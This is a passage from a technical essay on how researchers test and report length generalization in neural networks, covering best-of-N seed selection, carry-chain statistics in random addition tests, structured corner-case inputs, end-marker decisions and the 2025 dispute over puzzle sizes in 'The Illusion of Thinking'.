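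Reporting the best of N runs suits a claim that at least one run can succeed. Kaiser and Sutskever made such a claim when they wrote that theirs was the first neural network to learn an algorithm whose running time grows faster than the length of its input. A 99.5% failure rate doesn't contradict it. Best-of-N reporting is also reasonable when someone needs only one working network. Researchers can copy trained weights for free, so at a success rate of 0.5% they would need about 200 training runs on average and could then use the successful network indefinitely.

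Kaiser and Sutskever also averaged the outputs of five networks, a method called ensembling, and reported that these ensembles almost always generalised perfectly on binary tasks. They do not say whether they drew the five at random or from the networks that already did well on long numbers. If they drew them at random, this would be a strong result for ordinary users, because training five networks is practical and the method would rarely fail. Otherwise, the ensemble depends on the same selection as the single best run. Averaging works when the networks make different mistakes. Price and colleagues found that networks with different seeds failed on different products of small numbers padded with zeros, so averaging could remove those errors, but all of the networks failed on long carries.

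Selecting the best of many trained networks requires testing them on long inputs with known answers. But extrapolation is useful because a network can train on short problems, whose answers are easy to get, and then solve long problems whose answers nobody has. Multiplication avoids this difficulty because an ordinary program can compute any product, but that also makes a neural network unnecessary for the task. On a task without known answers to long inputs, a group with 729 networks would have no direct way to tell which few of them work.

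Selection uses little supervision compared with training on long examples. Choosing one network out of 729 provides at most about 9.5 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 729), while the answer to a single 2,000-bit multiplication contains up to 4,000 bits. A few test cases would be enough to eliminate most candidates, since a network that fails at 2,000 bits usually gets nearly every long product wrong. But selection raises the chance of getting a working network from 0.5% to 97%, so a claim that a network extrapolated from short examples alone omits a step the result depended on.

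For some tasks, checking an answer is easier than finding it. To check a sorted list, for example, one only has to confirm that it is in order and contains the same items as the original. On such tasks, researchers can pick the best network without supplying correct answers to long problems, so the objection mostly disappears.

A selection rule based on training data, such as the one Grefenstette and colleagues used, always avoids the problem, but theirs usually missed the most accurate network. Such a rule would probably have done worse in Kaiser and Sutskever's grid, because almost all of the networks fit the training data and only a few generalized to 2,000 bits.

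### Reporting every run

Freivalds and Liepins changed both the Neural GPU and how its results were reported. They criticised the original as fragile because its designers had trained 729 networks to find one that generalised well. Their own version has simpler weights, gates that can pass information to neighbouring cells, and activation functions that keep each value within hard upper and lower limits. It learned binary multiplication in about 800 training steps, compared with about 30,000 for the original. They trained five networks of each kind, plotted the average and spread of their results, and used the same range of training lengths as Kaiser and Sutskever.

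All five of their networks got nearly 100% of the output bits right on 200-bit numbers. On 2,000-bit numbers, all five exceeded 90% and two exceeded 99%. They claim in their introduction that all of the trained networks had less than 1% error on inputs 100 times longer than those in training, but only two of the five did. Because they reported every run, a reader can find the discrepancy.

The figures above are symbol accuracy, the more lenient score. Freivalds and Liepins also counted how many of 1,024 outputs at each length contained at least one wrong bit. The best of their five networks got 19 outputs wrong at 2,000 bits, so 98.1% were entirely right, just short of the 99% that Price and colleagues required to count a run as a success. Most of the networks also made a few mistakes on short inputs, and sometimes on examples they had trained on. Freivalds and Liepins acknowledged that a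 network that has truly inferred an algorithm should make no errors at any length, and suggested that training more networks might turn up a perfect one. That would mean searching through many runs, which they had set out to avoid.

Five runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If all five succeed, the true rate could be as low as 48%, and if two succeed, it could be anywhere from 5% to 85%. The same uncertainty applies to their test on decimal multiplication, in which they wrote each digit in binary and trained five networks on five-digit numbers. Two of the networks kept their error below 1% on 50-digit numbers.

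Reporting every run of the final design also doesn't show how the researchers arrived at it. Freivalds and Liepins compared their design choices, including different kinds of dropout, by accuracy on 200-bit numbers. Long inputs may therefore have influenced the design even though they weren't used to choose among the five final runs. This is less of a concern for the results at 2,000 bits, since the comparisons used shorter numbers.

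Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, isolated the effect of the seed by training one configuration 50 times. Their network was a small LSTM with attention, which lets it look back at any part of the input while it writes the output. The task was to replace each input symbol with three symbols from a set specific to that symbol. The network trained on 100,000 sequences of 5 to 10 symbols in which no symbol appeared twice. They then tested all 50 networks on 2,000 examples each of four kinds of sequence.

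| Test | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training (5–10 symbols, no repeats) | 99.73% | 99.85% | 99.88% |
| Repeated symbols | 45.70% | 86.67% | 99.85% |
| Short (1–4 symbols) | 32.80% | 64.36% | 96.35% |
| Long (11–15 symbols) | 0.15% | 32.09% | 97.60% |

All 50 networks look the same on the ordinary test, but on sequences only slightly longer than those in training, their accuracy ranges from almost nothing to nearly perfect. Accuracy varied this much even though Weber and colleagues had tuned the learning rate and dropout on sequences of 3 to 12 symbols with repeats, some of them longer than any in training, and had averaged over several seeds while tuning.

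Their experiment also shows a problem with picking a best run when there is more than one test. The network that did best on long sequences did worst on repeated symbols, and the one that did worst on long sequences got 98.55% on repeated symbols. Across the 50 runs, the two scores had a correlation of −0.71. Reporting the best score on each test would give 99.85%, 96.35% and 97.60% on the three unfamiliar kinds of sequence, an average of about 98%, while the best single network averaged 79.52%.

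## Testing on random long inputs

Even when a run is chosen fairly, tests on uniform random inputs often fail to distinguish a correct network from a nearly correct one. A random 2,000-bit sum behaves like a series of short sums that hardly affect each other, so it is not as much harder than a 20-bit sum as its length suggests.

### Carries in random sums

In binary addition, each column contains two bits and may receive a carry from the column to its right. A column with two 1s always sends out a carry, a column with two 0s never does, and a column with one of each does so only if it receives one. For random bits, these cases have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. A carry travels far only through an unbroken row of columns that each contain a 1 and a 0.

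When two random binary numbers are added, a carry starts at a given column with probability 1/4, and each further column passes it on with probability 1/2. The probability that a carry starts there and passes through at least k more columns is therefore 1/4 × (1/2)^k, which is 2^−32 for k = 30. A 2,000-bit sum has fewer than 2,000 columns where such a carry could start, so at most about 5 in 10 million random sums contain a carry that long.

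Izsak and Pippenger (2008), in *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants*, count the starting column as part of the carry chain, so a carry that passes through 30 more columns makes a chain of 31. The chain lengths below follow their convention. They also point out that carries in neighbouring columns can belong to different chains. In 0101 + 1111, all four columns send out a carry, but there are two chains of length two because the third column from the right starts a new carry.

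Computer designers have studied the longest chain for decades because it limits how fast some circuits can add. In *Addition in log2 n + O(1) Steps on Average*, Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues trace the question to a 1946 report by Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann, who showed that the longest chain in a sum of two random n-bit numbers averages at most about log2 n. Izsak and Pippenger quote a sharper formula by Donald Knuth, which gives an average of about log2 n − 0.67. For 2,000-bit numbers, the average is 10.3 columns, and about 92% of sums have a longest chain of 8 to 13 columns.

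The average length of the longest carry chain grows only with the logarithm of the input length, so making a random test longer adds little difficulty. Going from 20 bits to 2,000 multiplies the input length by 100 but adds only about seven columns to the longest chain. The numbers would have to be more than a billion bits long for the longest chain to average 30 columns.

The table below shows how a network would score on random tests if it always failed on sums with a carry chain of a certain length or more and added all other sums correctly.

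| Shortest chain the network gets wrong | Errors on random 200-bit sums | Errors on random 2,000-bit sums | Chance of no errors in 1,000 random 2,000-bit sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 columns | 8.9% | 62% | practically none |
| 15 columns | 0.28% | 3.0% | practically none |
| 20 columns | 0.009% | 0.09% | 39% |
| 25 columns | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 97% |
| 30 columns | 0.00001% | 0.0001% | 99.9% |

A network that fails when a carry must cross 25 columns still gets 99.997% of random 2,000-bit sums right, which most papers would round to 100%. Long random tests still have some value, because a network that fails at 15 columns would pass a 99% threshold at 200 bits but not at 2,000. An error-free result at 2,000 bits is therefore decent evidence that a network can carry across more than 15 columns.

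Choosing one of the two numbers by hand would not make the test harder. Beigel and colleagues proved their bound for any fixed second number, as long as the first is random. A column passes a carry on when its two bits differ, and a random bit differs from a fixed one half the time. To get long carry chains, a tester has to choose both numbers together.

In decimal, long chains are rarer still. *On the Number of Iterations Required by Von Neumann Addition* (Grübel and Reimers, 2001) gives the probabilities for any base b. A carry starts with probability (b − 1)/2b and continues with probability 1/b. In base 10, a carry starts 45% of the time and continues only 10% of the time, because 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9. The longest chain in a random 100-digit sum averages about 2.4 digits, and only about 4 such sums in 100,000 contain a chain of seven or more.

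Random products may be no better than random sums at testing long carries. Izsak and Pippenger studied circuits that multiply a random number by a fixed odd constant. These circuits add shifted copies of the random number, and the longest carry chain in the last addition has almost the same distribution as in a sum of two independent random numbers.

### What an error-free test proves

If a network gets a fraction p of some kind of input wrong, the chance that it makes no errors on N random inputs of that kind is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN) when p is small. This chance falls below 5% once pN exceeds 3. So if the network makes no errors on N random tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its error rate on that kind of input is below about 3/N.

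Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, seeing no cases among n patients puts the upper limit of the risk at 3/n and does not show that the treatment never causes the side effect.

Kaiser and Sutskever do not state how many 2,000-bit problems they tested. The lack of errors shows that the error rate was below about 3% if they tested 100 problems, or below 0.03% if they tested 10,000. They would have needed about 100,000 random 2,000-bit sums to have a 95% chance of catching the network that breaks at 25 columns, and more than three million to have the same chance of catching one that breaks at 30.

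The bound also holds only for the distribution that the tester samples. If some class of inputs makes up less than 3/N of that distribution, the network could fail on all of them and still have a good chance of passing N tests. About one in a million random 2,000-bit sums has a chain of 30 or more. Pairs of single-digit numbers padded with zeros to 100 digits are much rarer, at 100 in 10^200, so no feasible number of random tests will include one.

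Testers can get around this by building inputs that have the rare property. For addition, they can pick a carry chain length, build a sum containing a chain of that length, and fill in the remaining digits at random. The bound then applies to each chain length separately. For example, 300 error-free sums with 30-column chains would put the error rate on such sums below about 1%.

### How the Neural GPU did on structured inputs

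In 2016, Price and colleagues tested their addition networks on random 100-digit sums, and the networks got more than 99% of them entirely right. But on sums built to have long carries, the binary networks typically failed once a carry had to travel more than 20 digits, and most decimal networks stopped working reliably after 6 digits.

Random tests would have missed both limits. Price and colleagues give the chance that a random bit needs carrying k times as 2^−k, and conclude that random training and test examples won't reveal a failure to carry more than about 20 bits. The exact chance for a chain of k columns is half that, which makes little difference to the conclusion. For decimal numbers, the paper prints the chance as 10^k, which must be a misprint for 10^−k because a probability can't exceed 1.

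Random training data also contains few long carry chains. Kaiser and Sutskever spread their training sums evenly over lengths up to 20 bits. If they drew the numbers uniformly, only about 3 of the roughly 200,000 sums would have contained a carry chain of length 15 or more. A network could fail on chains that long and still make almost no training errors.

Price and colleagues then added training examples with long carries. The resulting networks usually handled 20-step carries, the longest that fit into their training numbers, but still failed at 30 steps. So a shortage of examples explains only part of the failure. If the networks had learned that a carry continues until some column stops it, 30 steps should have been no harder than 20. They handled random numbers five times as long as those in training, but not carries one and a half times as long as the longest in training. A few seeds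 produced networks that carried much further.

Multiplication had similar problems. A network with less than 1% error on random 100-digit decimal numbers failed much more often on pairs whose product was 10^100 or 10^100 − 1. Small examples of such pairs are 8 × 125 = 1,000 and 27 × 37 = 999, whose products differ by one but have no digit in common. To get even the first digit of such a product right, the network has to get everything below it exactly right, which few random products require.

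Some failures involved very small numbers padded with zeros. One network correctly multiplied 2 by 2 as single digits, but when Price and colleagues put 99 zeros in front of each 2, it wrote a block of stray digits where there should have been only zeros. It also got the padded versions of 2 × 1, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4 wrong, but 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 3 × 5 right. One trained network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits when they were padded.

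A person can ignore the padding zeros, but the Neural GPU runs its update 201 times on the padded problem and only three times on the plain one. Any small error the update makes on a grid of zeros therefore has many more chances to grow.

Averaging several networks could remove the padding errors, which differed from seed to seed, but not the carry errors, which all the networks shared. The padding errors seem to come from the particular weights each network learned, while the carry errors more likely come from the architecture or training data. Kaiser and Sutskever's five-network ensembles could have removed the padding errors but kept the carry errors, in which case they would have looked perfect on random inputs.

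### Copying repeated symbols

Random inputs are a good test of copying if the network copies by position, as the Neural Turing Machine did. But a network can also copy by matching, which means finding the last few symbols it wrote somewhere in the input and then writing the symbol that follows them. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can do this with a component called an induction head.

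Copying by matching goes wrong when the same few symbols occur in more than one place. A string of n random digits has about n²/2 pairs of positions, and the m-digit blocks starting at any two positions are the same with probability 10^−m. A six-digit block therefore repeats in only about 0.3% of random 80-digit strings, so a network that copies by matching six digits would get at least 99.7% of them right. In a string of eighty 7s, every six-digit block is the same, so matching can't determine how far the network has got.

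In *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested two language models on random numbers and on strings of the same digit repeated. With four worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 copied random numbers of up to 80 digits almost perfectly, but it could not reliably copy more than 30 repetitions of a single digit.

The other model, T5, was trained further to copy random numbers of up to 5 digits. It got nearly all random 7-digit numbers right, and its few errors involved repeating patterns of digits. For example, it copied 606065 as 6065. On numbers made of one digit repeated five times, its accuracy fell below 80%, although it had trained on five-digit numbers. Only 1 in 10,000 random five-digit strings consists of a single repeated digit, so a test on random strings would have shown almost none of these errors.

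T5's failure on five repeated digits can't be a failure to extrapolate in length. Qian and colleagues also trained a T5 model on these hard cases, using repeating numbers of up to 80 digits, but it still fell short of 100% accuracy on long repeats within that range. The Neural GPU did better within its training range, where it usually handled long carries.

Two later studies support matching as the explanation. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) treated copying with and without repeated symbols as separate tasks. Networks generalized well to longer sequences when trained on sequences without repeats, but poorly when trained on sequences with repeats. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) varied how repetitive the training data was. The network trained on the least repetitive data did well on similar data and much worse on more repetitive data, which the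 researchers called preliminary evidence that it had learned to match. Once at least three symbols in a row matched, the networks also attended more to the matching symbols than to the correct position, unless their training data was highly repetitive.

The weakness persists in much larger models. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings of 1,000 symbols. They built each string by repeating a block of 4 to 10 symbols, then flipped each symbol with some probability. A lower probability left more of the repetition intact. All three models copied less accurately as more of the repetition survived. Because every string had the same length, length can't explain the drop. Wen and colleagues chose repetitive strings, so their results do not show how often these models miscopy ordinary text.

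Random inputs can also restrict a test to a narrow range of answers. Kaiser and Sutskever tested sorting a sequence of bits, which requires counting the zeros, and found no errors at any length up to about 4,000. If they drew the bits at random, all but about two in a million of the 4,000-bit sequences had between 1,850 and 2,150 zeros. A count that was off by one would still have produced a wrong answer, but the test would have included almost no sequences that were mostly zeros or mostly ones.

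### Whether accuracy on random inputs is enough

Much of machine learning aims for a low error rate on the inputs a system will actually receive, and a network that gets one long sum in 34,000 wrong could be good enough for many purposes. Computer designers have also relied on long carries being rare. The addition method that grew out of the 1946 report repeats a simple step until no carries are left. Beigel and colleagues showed that this takes about log2 n steps on average, and about n in the worst case. A long carry slows this method down but never makes its answer wrong, whereas in the Neural GPU it produces a wrong answer.

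Average accuracy also depends on the inputs, and few real uses involve uniformly random numbers. People often add 1 to numbers like 99,999. Most computers store −1 as a row of ones, so adding 1 to it carries through every column. Numbers in a fixed-width field usually start with zeros, and one of the multiplication networks failed 38 times out of 100 on this kind of input. A score on uniform random numbers may therefore be a poor guide to average accuracy in practice.

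A more serious objection to structured tests is that they can change an input's length and its content at once. When Price and colleagues padded 2 × 2 to 100 digits, they made the input longer than any in training and also almost entirely zeros, whereas about 10% of the digits in a random decimal number are zeros. A network might handle longer numbers of the kind it trained on and fail only because the digits are unusual. To separate the two effects, they would have needed to pad the same problems to 20 digits, a length within the training range, but they report only the version with 99 zeros in front. The copying test by Wen and colleagues avoids this problem by fixing the length and changing only the amount of repetition.

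The objection is weaker for long carries. A 30-step carry can't occur in a 20-digit sum, so longer carries are part of what makes longer sums harder, and a network that has learned to add longer numbers should handle them. The decimal networks, however, failed on carries of around seven digits, which easily fit into a 20-digit number. Price and colleagues do not state how long the numbers in their carry tests were, but the failures suggest that most decimal networks had not fully learned to add even numbers of the length they trained on.

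Whether these failures refute the original claims depends on the wording. Kaiser and Sutskever wrote that they saw "no single error on any inputs we tested", which later failures on other inputs don't contradict. They also claimed that the multiplication algorithm their network had learned generalised perfectly, as far as they could test it. The limit they had in mind was length, because their software could not handle inputs much longer than 2,000 bits, and they did not mention the kind of input as a limit.

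Average accuracy can't support the stronger claim in the title "Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms". A procedure that drops a carry after 20 columns approximates addition well, but it is not an addition algorithm. The objection about padding also conflicts with the paper's definition of the task, which explicitly allows numbers to start with zeros so that shorter numbers can fill the available space. A padded 2 × 2 is therefore an ordinary input.

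The evidence against Kaiser and Sutskever's own networks is less direct. The padding failures came from decimal multiplication, which they said they had not managed to teach their networks. The failures on binary carries are closer to their claim, but Price and colleagues found them in networks they had trained themselves. The best networks from the original grid search may have handled longer carry chains, but the original tests can't show whether they did, because random 2,000-bit sums almost never contain a chain of 25 or more.

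Price and colleagues also worded their claim loosely. In their abstract, they describe networks that "correctly generalize to arbitrarily long numbers" yet fail on symmetric, atypical inputs. Since the networks fail on some long numbers, "generalize" there can only mean accuracy on random ones. A claim such as "more than 99% of uniformly random 100-digit sums, and carries of up to 20 steps" would have described what the networks could do.

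Price and colleagues could build hard sums because they knew how addition works and where a shortcut would fail. The padded products were a less obvious test, since leading zeros don't make multiplication inherently harder. Kant considered it nearly impossible to verify the corner cases of networks that answer directly without writing out a program. A structured test covers only the corner cases someone thought of, but an automatic search for counterexamples can find others.

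## Choosing the lengths to test

Even when a researcher picks runs fairly and builds good test inputs, the conclusion can depend on how long those inputs are. Kaiser and Sutskever compared three networks on binary addition, each trained on numbers of up to 20 bits. The scores below are sequence accuracies.

| Bits in each number | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
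| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 100 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Tests that stopped at 25 bits would have shown two networks extrapolating perfectly, while tests only at 200 bits or more would have shown one network succeeding and two failing completely. Joulin and Mikolov, who designed the stack network, had tested it only up to the equivalent of two 30-bit numbers, well short of the length at which it fails completely in this comparison.

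The last row has the same problem, since the software set the 2,000-bit ceiling, not a hypothesis about the network. A network that starts to fail at 2,500 bits and one that never fails would both score 100%, so the result gives a lower bound on the length at which the Neural GPU begins to fail.

### Small errors in long outputs

If a network gets each output symbol wrong with probability 0.0001 and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* symbols of an output right with probability 0.9999^*n*.

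| Output length | Symbol accuracy | Sequence accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.99% | 99.8% |
| 200 | 99.99% | 98.0% |
| 2,000 | 99.99% | 81.9% |
| 20,000 | 99.99% | 13.5% |

This network's accuracy per symbol is the same at every length, but with a pass mark of 99% sequence accuracy, it would pass at 100 symbols and fail at 200. A drop in sequence accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network has stopped following the procedure at some length.

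The same formula can predict accuracy at one length from accuracy at another, but its predictions fail for the two weaker networks above. The stack network's 88% at 100 bits implies an error rate of about 0.13% per bit, which would give 77% at 200 bits. Kaiser and Sutskever measured 0%. The LSTM's 73% at 25 bits would give 78% at 20 bits and 28% at 100, but they measured 100% and 0%. Accuracy fell much more suddenly in both networks than it would have if errors were independent, so extrapolating a smooth curve from short tests would have been badly wrong.

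Failures can be abrupt for several reasons. A fixed memory can fill up, as the Neural Turing Machine's did. Small inaccuracies can build up until they change the answer. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) attributed slight declines on long inputs to such inaccuracies in a network's internal state and memory. Long inputs can also produce internal values that the network has never handled. The same researchers trained Transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols. The first-layer activations for strings of 50 symbols looked much like those for 40, but at 150 they were completely different.

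Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, found a case in which a network failed because of the range of its node labels, not the size of the graph. The network had learned to carry out depth-first search, a way of exploring a graph, on graphs with 16 nodes, but it failed on a 16-node piece cut from a 64-node graph. The benchmark labels each node with its position as a fraction of the whole graph, so the labels in the piece covered only the range from 0 to 0.25 instead of 0 to 1.

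### Tuning, training range and computation

A score at a given length also depends on which lengths the researchers used for tuning. Mahdavi and colleagues used a benchmark of 30 textbook algorithms. Its validation problems, which are set aside for choosing among models, are as large as the training problems, while its test problems are larger. On one task, finding the edges whose removal would split a graph, test accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90% after validation accuracy was almost perfect. On another, models that all scored 99.5% on validation problems differed on test problems, with some scoring around 60% and others around 80%.

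Researchers need to validate on problems larger than the training size to decide when to stop training and which of these models to keep, but the scores at those larger sizes then partly reflect the selection. A reasonable compromise is to tune at intermediate lengths and report results only at longer ones. Freivalds and Liepins came close to this when they compared designs at 200 bits and then tested at 2,000.

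The training range also affects where failure begins. Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber (2018), in *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages*, trained small LSTMs on strings such as a run of *a*s followed by equally long runs of *b*s and *c*s. Like most of Joulin and Mikolov's counting patterns, these languages have one string per run length, so the researchers could test every length in order. After each pass through the training data, they tested longer and longer strings until the network had failed five times, and recorded the lengths of the first and fifth failures.

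They compared training ranges of 1–30, 1–50 and 50–100, and found that networks trained on wider ranges generally extrapolated further. The networks trained on 50–100 always failed on the shortest string of the three-letter language, so their first failing length was the lowest possible. Measured by the fifth failing length, they did slightly better than the other two groups. The mix of lengths within the range also mattered. Networks trained mostly on long strings made errors on some strings shorter than the longest ones in training.

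Even with the training range fixed, results varied between runs. Suzgun and colleagues trained ten runs with different starting weights, and all reached a similar training loss, but each first failed at a different length. Weber and colleagues' 50 runs had also differed on long sequences.

Delétang and colleagues trained a recurrent network with a stack to reverse strings and found a sharp threshold in the training range. When the training strings were all shorter than 10 symbols, the network failed on longer ones, probably because it had memorised the few short strings. When they ranged up to 40 symbols, the best network was perfect on strings of up to 500. The ratio of test length to training length, which papers often quote, is therefore hard to interpret by itself. A failure at ten times the training length may only mean that the training strings were too short for the network to learn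 the rule.

The third dependency is how much computation a network does on a long input. The Neural GPU's designers set its number of steps equal to the number of input symbols, so part of its success at 2,000 bits comes from their decision about how computation should grow. Delétang and colleagues made similar decisions for their Tape-RNN, a recurrent network with a memory tape it can move along. They enlarged the tape for long tests and padded the input with blank symbols to give the network time to compute. They tried no padding, padding as long as the input, and padding twice as long, and kept the setting that worked best.

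A network that runs for too few steps can look as if it learned the wrong rule. The best Tape-RNN scored only 58.5% on binary multiplication, where guessing gives 50%. Delétang and colleagues noted that multiplication takes a quadratic number of steps, which their networks could not perform. Running a network for different numbers of steps on inputs of one length would help show whether it learned the wrong rule or had too few steps.

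### Knowing when to stop

A network that writes its answer one symbol at a time has to decide when the answer is finished, usually by writing an end marker, and it can fail a long test on that decision alone. Suzgun and colleagues gave one network a run of 1,000 *a*s followed by 1,000 *b*s, and it predicted the end of the string three symbols early. It got 1,997 of its 2,000 output symbols right (99.85%), but the output still counts as wrong.

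Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, separated a network's ability to produce the right content from its ability to stop at the right point. They used SCAN, an artificial language in which a command such as "walk left twice" translates into a list of actions. They trained networks on action lists up to a cutoff length, tested them on longer ones, and compared three conditions. In the first, the network chose where to stop. In the second, they blocked its end marker and gave it the correct length. In the third, they also removed end markers from the training data. The table shows the median sequence accuracy of five runs.

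| Network | Longest training output | Network chooses where to stop | Correct length given | Correct length given, no end markers in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 22 actions | 16% | 18% | 61% |
| LSTM | 24 actions | 8% | 46% | 57% |
| LSTM | 26 actions | 61% | 71% | 83% |
| LSTM | 40 actions | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Transformer | 22 actions | 0% | 53% | 58% |
| Transformer | 40 actions | 0% | 97% | 100% |

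With the 40-action cutoff, the Transformer scored 0% when it had to decide when to stop and 97% when it didn't. A researcher who saw only the first score would conclude that it couldn't produce long outputs.

The LSTM with the 22-action cutoff is different because giving it the correct length raised its score by only two points, while removing end markers from training raised it by another 43. Learning to stop can therefore damage the content of the output as well. Newman and colleagues found that LSTMs trained to predict the end could get stuck in one region of their internal states once the end marker became the most likely prediction. In a separate test on matching brackets, LSTMs trained this way tracked their position in the sequence more closely than the task required, which worked poorly at positions they had never reached in training.

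Part of the jump between 22 and 26 actions comes from the kinds of command tested, not their length. About 80% of the test commands at the 22-action cutoff share one pattern. The shortest version of that pattern takes 24 actions, so the training data never included it. Moving the cutoff by a few actions therefore changes which kinds of command are new, as well as the lengths tested.

A network without an end marker can't be used alone, because someone has to supply the correct output length. Removing end markers also gave no consistent improvement on German-to-English translation. Newman and colleagues suspected this was because ordinary sentences contain other clues to their length.

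In all their tasks, Delétang and colleagues added one blank symbol to the input for each symbol of the answer. Their networks never had to predict where the answer ended, so the scores measure only whether its symbols were correct.

### Reporting accuracy across lengths

The most informative way to report results is to plot accuracy against length, covering the training range and every longer length tested, and to state the number of test cases at each length. The plot shows whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly, and whether the network still made no errors at the longest length tested.

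Researchers who need a single number can report the length at which accuracy first drops below a stated threshold. For the stack network, sequence accuracy fell below 50% between 100 and 200 bits. For the Neural GPU, this length can only be reported as above 2,000 bits. Suzgun and colleagues warned against relying on the first error, since a network that fails at length 7 might succeed at every longer length up to 1,000. The fifth failing length is less sensitive to an isolated failure.

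Another option is to average accuracy over a fixed range of lengths. Delétang and colleagues did this for 20,910 trained models across 15 tasks. They drew training lengths uniformly from 1 to 40 and averaged symbol accuracy over lengths 41 to 500, counting a score of at least 90% as successful generalization. Because everyone who uses their benchmark tests the same lengths, researchers can't choose a maximum length just below the point where their own network fails.

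But the average still leaves out a lot. The table below gives it for four made-up networks on a task whose output is as long as its input. Every symbol is 0 or 1, so guessing gets half of them right.

| Made-up network | Average symbol accuracy, lengths 41–500 | Counts as success? | Length at which most outputs contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect up to 100, then guesses | 56.5% | no | 101 |
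| Perfect up to 408, then guesses | 90% | yes | 409 |
| 10% of symbols wrong at every length | 90% | yes | 7 |
| 0.1% of symbols wrong at every length | 99.9% | yes | 693 |

The first network extrapolates perfectly to two and a half times the longest training length, yet its score is close to chance. The second and third have the same score, although one is perfect over most of the range and the other makes at least one error in almost every long output. About half of the 15 tasks have a one-symbol answer, and for those, symbol and sequence accuracy are the same.

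Delétang and colleagues also used best-of-N reporting. They trained ten seeds for each setting and published the highest score, because they wanted to know whether an architecture can learn the right procedure at all. They gave the averages over seeds in an appendix. On binary addition, the Tape-RNN's best score was 100% and its average was 74.3%. Its best score was at least 90% on 11 of the 15 tasks, but its average reached that level on only 6.

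Each Tape-RNN result is the best of 180 runs, covering three learning rates, three amounts of computing time, two numbers of tapes and ten seeds, while each LSTM result is the best of 30. The winning settings were also chosen by their scores on lengths 41 to 500, the same lengths used for the reported results. The Tape-RNN's lead on addition, where the best LSTM scored only 55.5%, is too large for these choices to explain, but smaller differences in the results are less reliable.

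They called success on lengths up to 500 strong evidence that the model had learned the correct algorithm, but wrote that they could not strictly claim generalization to inputs of any length.

### Lengths that understate ability

A poor choice of test sizes can also make a system look worse than it is. This was at issue in a 2025 dispute over language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. That June, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested several such models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles whose size they could vary. They reported that accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which requires moving a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small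 boat under rules about who may be left together.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected within days that some of the puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues had kept the boat at three seats as the number of pairs grew, but a three-seat boat cannot get six or more pairs across. Their program scored every answer to these puzzles as a failure, and would have done so even if the answer correctly said the puzzle was impossible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication published in July, states that a three-seat boat works for up to five pairs and a boat with four or more seats works for any number. It tested only solvable sizes.

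Lawsen's second objection was about answer length. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with *N* disks takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, and each move takes about 10 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so a solution for 12 disks fits within a limit of 64,000 tokens, but one for 13 does not. Lawsen also pointed to models that stopped partway and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer short, which would be a stopping error of the kind Newman and colleagues studied.

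However, output limits can't explain the puzzle sizes at which accuracy began to collapse. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment put the limit at 6 or 7 disks, close to those sizes, because it assumed that models rewrote the full list of moves at every step. Commenters pointed out that they don't, and Lawsen acknowledged that the corrected limit is well above the sizes at which accuracy collapsed.

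Shojaee and colleagues later revised their paper, dropping Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but kept their main conclusion. With 8 disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, long before the model could have reached its output limit. Most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

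Plotting accuracy against the number of disks also makes the collapse look sharper than it may be. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a model that got 0.5% of its moves wrong, independently, would solve 86% of puzzles with 5 disks, 53% with 7, 28% with 8 and under 1% with 10. Its accuracy would fall steeply even though its error rate per move stayed the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10 disks. With a constant error rate, the first error would come at about the same point in both.

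Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy, though from too few trials for firm conclusions. Writing out the 32,767 moves would have taken over 300,000 tokens, while the programs took fewer than 5,000. This shows that the models could produce the algorithm, a standard programming example they had probably seen in training, but not that they could carry it out. When Shojaee and colleagues gave models the algorithm in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without it. These findings are compatible because a system can state a procedure correctly and still make mistakes over hundreds of steps.

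These results all describe models from the first half of 2025, so the sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to where later models fail. Researchers have kept using the puzzles, and *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) includes River Crossing, which has 2^(2*n*+1) possible arrangements for *n* pairs, many of which break the safety rule. Three pairs give only 128 arrangements, so a simple program can check them all and confirm that a solution exists before researchers score a model on the puzzle.

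## Inspecting or proving the learned procedure instead of sampling inputs

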